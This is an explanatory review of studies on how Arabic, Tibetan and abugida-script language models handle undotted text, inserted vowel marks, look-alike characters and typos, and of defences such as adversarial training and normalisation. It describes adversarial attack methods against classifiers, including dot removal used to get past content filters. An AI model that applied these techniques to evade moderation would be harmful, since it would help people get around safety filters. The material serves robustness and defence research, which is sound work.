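Much of the information in written Arabic is in small dots and optional marks around the letters, which writers can drop, add or change without altering the main strokes.

### Dots, vowel marks and dialects

Inside a word, the Arabic letters for *b*, *t*, *th*, *n* and *y* share one basic shape and differ only in the number and position of their dots. Without the dots, حبوب (*ḥubūb*, "cereal") and جنوب (*janūb*, "south") look identical.

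Most Arabic letters stand for consonants or long vowels. Marks above and below them can show the short vowels, but ordinary writing leaves these marks out, so readers rely on context to tell whether كتب is *kataba* ("he wrote") or *kutub* ("books"). Computers store each vowel mark as an extra character after its letter, but they store a letter and its dots as a single character. A program can therefore delete vowel marks easily, but it has to guess missing dots.

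The spelling of an Arabic word can also vary by region. Newspapers and officials use Modern Standard Arabic, but many people post on social media in one of roughly 25 dialects.

### Posts without dots

Around 2021, some Arabic speakers began using special keyboards and apps to remove the dots from their posts and get past content filters. Rom and Bar (2021), in *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, think most native speakers can still read such posts. Tokenizers usually fail on these posts because some of the undotted shapes are not letters of modern Arabic, and the tokenizer replaces words that contain them with a marker for "unknown".

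Rom and Bar fine-tuned CAMeLBERT, an encoder pretrained on classical, standard and dialect Arabic, on normal text and then stripped the dots from the test data. They compared three remedies, none of which retrains the encoder:

- **Undotted vocabulary:** They removed the dots from all 30,000 entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. This made 5,852 of the entries identical to others.
- **Extended vocabulary:** They kept the dotted entries and added 17,280 undotted forms, each with the index number of its dotted original. The tokenizer can then read both kinds of text.
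- **Restored dots:** They trained a translation model, AReDotter, on 10 million tweets paired with undotted copies. It puts the dots back before the text reaches the encoder.

The table gives F1 scores for judging the sentiment of tweets and for finding names.

| Input | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 70.6 | 81.4 |
| Undotted text | 44.9 | 9.2 |
| With undotted vocabulary | 64.5 | 72.9 |
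| With extended vocabulary | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| With restored dots | 68.3 | 68.0 |

On each task, the best remedy recovered about 90% of the loss. Restoring the dots worked best for sentiment but worst for names. Rom and Bar suspect that the translation model sometimes writes words that don't belong in the text, which matters more when the task is to find particular words.

A program removed the dots here too. But someone who removes every dot has few other choices to make, so the artificial text should resemble real undotted posts more closely than random homophones resemble real Chinese disguises. The main risk is that an app encodes the dotless letters with different character codes from those the tokenizer has learned.

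### Five Arabic encoders under attack

In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (July 2026) tested whether adversarial training helps. They fine-tuned five encoders to tell positive tweets from negative ones. AraBERT had been trained mainly on Modern Standard Arabic, while the training data for MARBERT and CAMeLBERT also included dialects. The two multilingual models were mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and XLM-T, whose training data included tweets.

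Three of the six attacks change characters. One inserts vowel marks, one swaps look-alike letters such as ح and خ, and one respells words to imitate another dialect. The table gives percent accuracy on clean tweets, then accuracy under each attack before and after adversarial training.

| Encoder | Clean | Vowel marks | Look-alike letters | Dialect spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94 | 2 → 22.6 | 0 → 20.9 | 91 → 92.9 |
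| CAMeLBERT | 95 | 15 → 30.4 | 17 → 33.9 | 64 → 78.1 |
| mBERT | 87 | 45 → 55.7 | 48 → 57.4 | 65 → 80.4 |
| XLM-T | 94 | 65 → 73.0 | 73 → 79.1 | 80 → 88.4 |
| MARBERT | 99 | 94 → 95.7 | 86 → 89.6 | 97 → 98.8 |

Adversarial training helped every encoder. It lowered clean accuracy by only 1 to 2 points and increased training time by only 25% to 40%. But on the first two attacks, AraBERT and CAMeLBERT still scored far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 40 points on paraphrased tweets, compared with 11 points each for vowel marks and look-alike letters. A likely reason is that a paraphrase consists of words the encoder already knows, while an inserted mark can break a familiar word into odd pieces.

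AraBERT scored only 2%, although an encoder that could not understand the marked text at all would still be right about half the time. Alajmi and colleagues tailored the altered tweets to each encoder, so the attack presumably searched for marks that flipped the encoder's answer. It inserted various marks, not necessarily the correct ones. Correctly marked text, such as a children's book, would probably cause far fewer errors.

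The scores after training are also less precise than they look. All ten scores for vowel marks and look-alike letters are multiples of 1/115 (AraBERT's 22.61% is 26 out of 115), which suggests that these tests used only 115 tweets. If so, MARBERT's improvement on vowel marks amounts to two tweets.

#### Why MARBERT held up

Alajmi and colleagues attribute MARBERT's strength to its varied pretraining data, which included tweets in many dialects, some of them mixing Arabic with other scripts. The results for the best and worst encoders fit this explanation, as does the result for XLM-T, which also learned from tweets and came second. MARBERT's advantage was largely limited to spelling changes. Paraphrasing cut its accuracy to 14%, the same as AraBERT's.

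CAMeLBERT is the main counterexample. It was trained on classical, standard and dialect Arabic, yet adding vowel marks reduced its score to 15%. Training on varied dialects is therefore not enough, although the informal spelling of tweets might still be what helped.

The tokenizers could also contribute. Some BERT tokenizers delete accents and similar marks before splitting the text, so added vowels would hardly affect an encoder that uses one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because deleting marks would not protect MARBERT against look-alike letters, and its accuracy on marked text did fall by five points. MARBERT also had the highest accuracy on clean text, and it is harder for an attack to change an answer to which a model assigns high probability. The five encoders differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the cause. Isolating it would require two encoders of the same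 design, one pretrained with tweets and one without.

#### Deleting the marks instead

A program can delete vowel marks before the text reaches the encoder, which is a more direct remedy than adversarial training. Alajmi and colleagues did not try this, but the original tweets had no vowel marks, so deletion would have restored every marked tweet to the original and returned AraBERT to 94%. Deletion would also erase the marks that writers occasionally add to show which word they mean, but an encoder trained on unmarked text has learned little from them. It takes much less computation than translating from images of the text, the other defence that worked well on vowel marks.

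Swaps between look-alike letters are harder to handle. Removing all dots would cancel most of them, because letters such as ح and خ would then have the same shape, but it would also make some different words identical. In Rom and Bar's tests, undotted text with an undotted vocabulary scored 6 to 9 points lower than normal text. An encoder pretrained on undotted Arabic might lose less, just as the Chinese encoder pretrained on pinyin without index numbers lost little on clean text. Even a 9-point loss could be acceptable for a filter under heavy attack.

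### Tibetan

Tibetan has 30 consonant letters and 4 vowel signs. Like many scripts of South and South-East Asia, it is an abugida, in which a consonant letter carries a default vowel unless a sign above or below it indicates another. Letters combine into syllables, partly by stacking, and a small raised dot called a *tsheg* separates the syllables, as in the two-syllable word བོད་ཡིག (*bod yig*, "Tibetan writing"). Many letters look alike, such as པ (*pa*) and བ (*ba*), so a small change often produces another valid syllable.

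The first attack on Tibetan models, TSAttacker, replaces syllables with others that occur in similar contexts. Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, tested it on two sizes of CINO, an encoder for minority languages of China. The attack lowered accuracy at classifying news and sentiment by 22 to 39 points, and the larger version was not reliably more robust. They also report attack success rates of 64% to 76%. These rates are too high to match the accuracy losses if they count only correct answers turned wrong, so they apparently also count wrong answers turned right.

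A later attack, *TSCheater* (Cao, Gesang and colleagues, 2024), replaces syllables with look-alikes, which it finds by drawing 18,833 syllables as images and comparing every pair. It queries the model to choose which syllables to replace, much as Argot does. The attack reduced accuracy by 47 to 57 points on news headlines and by 28 to 45 on sentiment. When it replaced single syllables, it altered an average of fewer than three letters per headline.

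#### How people judged the texts

Accuracy loss doesn't show whether people would accept the altered text, so the researchers also measured how many letters had changed and how similar the two versions were in appearance and meaning. Finally, they had people rate the texts. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A program first discarded texts in which the number of edits exceeded a tenth of the length. Three annotators then saw each remaining text beside its original and rated it from 1 (clearly altered in look or meaning) to 5 (no noticeable change). A text passed only if all three gave it a 4 or 5.

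The 593 texts that passed form a test collection called AdvTS. TSCheater produced 377 of them and TSAttacker 167. Only 49 came from TSTricker, an attack that takes its replacements from language models, even though it reduced accuracy about as much as TSCheater. An attack can therefore look powerful mainly because it changes what the text says. As in the Argot study, the ratings do not show how easily someone could read the altered text without seeing the original.

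The attacks that produced the AdvTS texts targeted a different encoder, Tibetan-BERT. Three sizes of CINO still got only 56% to 57% of the texts right on average, and size again made little difference. The researchers attacked and tested models but did not train a defence. They suggest that TSCheater would also work on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, but tested it only on Tibetan.

### Same look, different codes, in six languages

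In other abugidas, different sequences of characters can look the same on screen. For example, a writer may type a vowel sign twice, type two signs in the wrong order, or build one Khmer vowel sign from two others. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation for Abugidas by Glyph Perturbation*, Kaing, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained models to translate such text from Bengali, Hindi, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Thai into English.

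Their program collects the combinations of a consonant and its signs that occur in the training text. It draws each combination as an image, blanks out the consonant and compares the rest, then replaces combinations in the training sentences with others that look identical. The tokenizer also cuts the altered sentence in a different way each time. The model learns from the original sentence x, the altered sentence x′ and the English translation y by minimising

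loss = −½ log p(y | x) − ½ log p(y | x′) + 0.2 × D

where D measures how far the model's predictions for the two versions differ. The last term rewards the model for giving both the same translation.

For the test, Kaing and colleagues took look-alikes from web pages and excluded every form that occurred in the training text. They also trained a model the same way, but with random insertions, deletions, swaps and substitutions instead of look-alikes. The table gives BLEU scores on clean text, then on altered text.

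| Language | Ordinary model | Trained with random edits | Trained with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 17.0 → 2.2 | 19.7 → 10.2 | 19.5 → 12.7 |
| Hindi | 25.6 → 2.9 | 27.9 → 12.1 | 28.1 → 10.0 |
| Burmese | 19.7 → 4.1 | 22.3 → 17.5 | 22.1 → 16.4 |
| Khmer | 22.0 → 1.9 | 23.9 → 13.7 | 23.6 → 21.4 |
| Lao | 15.8 → 3.2 | 18.7 → 15.5 | 18.5 → 17.0 |
| Thai | 20.6 → 3.9 | 23.2 → 14.0 | 23.0 → 18.7 |

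Both kinds of training greatly improved translation of altered text and also improved translation of clean text. Averaged over the six languages, the ordinary model scored 3.0 on altered text. Varying how the text was split and rewarding consistent answers, without any character noise, raised the score to 10.4. Training with random edits raised it to 13.8, and training with look-alikes raised it to 16.0. Much of the benefit again came from varied input of any kind.

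Random edits even beat look-alikes for Hindi and Burmese. Kaing and colleagues point out that carefully edited training text contains few look-alikes to learn from. Accepting replacements that look slightly different raised the Hindi score to 13.1 but lowered the score on clean text by 1.3 points.

The test is harsh, because it alters every combination that has a look-alike. In one Hindi example, the program repeated one vowel sign more than twenty times in a word. Simple rules that delete repeated signs and put the others in a standard order might undo many of these changes, just as deleting vowel marks does in Arabic. Kaing and colleagues argue that there are too many patterns to write such rules by hand, but they did not compare their training with any rules of this kind.

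### Learning from people's corrections

Nearly all the training so far used errors generated by programs. Wikipedia's edit history offers an alternative, because each correction leaves one version of a sentence with the error and one without it. In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) continued pretraining multilingual encoders on such pairs and on learners' sentences that native speakers had rewritten, using a contrastive loss, as RoCBert does.

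Cooper Stickland and colleagues built their tests by inserting misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history into clean sentences. One Hindi error turns स्कूल ("school") into सकउल, separating letters that the correct form joins. Language experts judged 95.4% of the Hindi sentences realistic when 5% of the words contained errors. The Japanese and Chinese versions reached 92.3% and 86.2%, below the required 95%, so the researchers left them out.

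The extra pretraining raised accuracy at recognising the intent of noisy flight requests by 4.9 points. F1 for finding details in the requests, such as cities and dates, rose by 18.4 points. The errors had lowered the encoder XLM-R's score on that task by only 9 points, so the training must have improved more than its resistance to errors. The gain was just 0.7 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another. These are averages over several languages, most of them European, so they do not show how much Hindi benefited. The errors in training and testing also came largely from the same source, though in this case the source was people.

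*destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to withstand rewording of Bengali text rather than character errors. It found that adversarial training on several kinds of rewording at once made all of those attacks less successful. MuRIL, an encoder for many Indian languages, was also more robust than encoders made specifically for Bengali. This is another hint that broad pretraining data may help, but again the models differ in other ways.

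### Keyboard typos across scripts

In a July 2026 study published at ACL, a leading language technology conference, Zhao and colleagues tested large language models with simulated typos for the keyboards of 12 languages. Their program hits neighbouring keys, adds or omits letters, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. People judged these typos clearly more natural than random ones in Hindi, Bengali and Russian, but not in Arabic, so the Arabic results are weaker evidence about real typing.

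The table shows the percentage of its score that each of three model families lost with one typo per ten words. A negative number means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
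| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

The results only partly support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that models cope best with languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin script. Gemma lost nothing in Greek, and Qwen lost slightly more in English than in Russian or Arabic. Hindi is the only language in which all three families lost more than 8%. OLMo's small loss in Bengali means little because the model was trained mostly on English and scored only 20.3 on clean Bengali, so its score had little room to fall.

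The typos hurt performance more on math problems than on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not narrow the performance gap between clean questions and questions with typos. Zhao and colleagues recommend pretraining on noisy text in many languages, but they tested only existing models.
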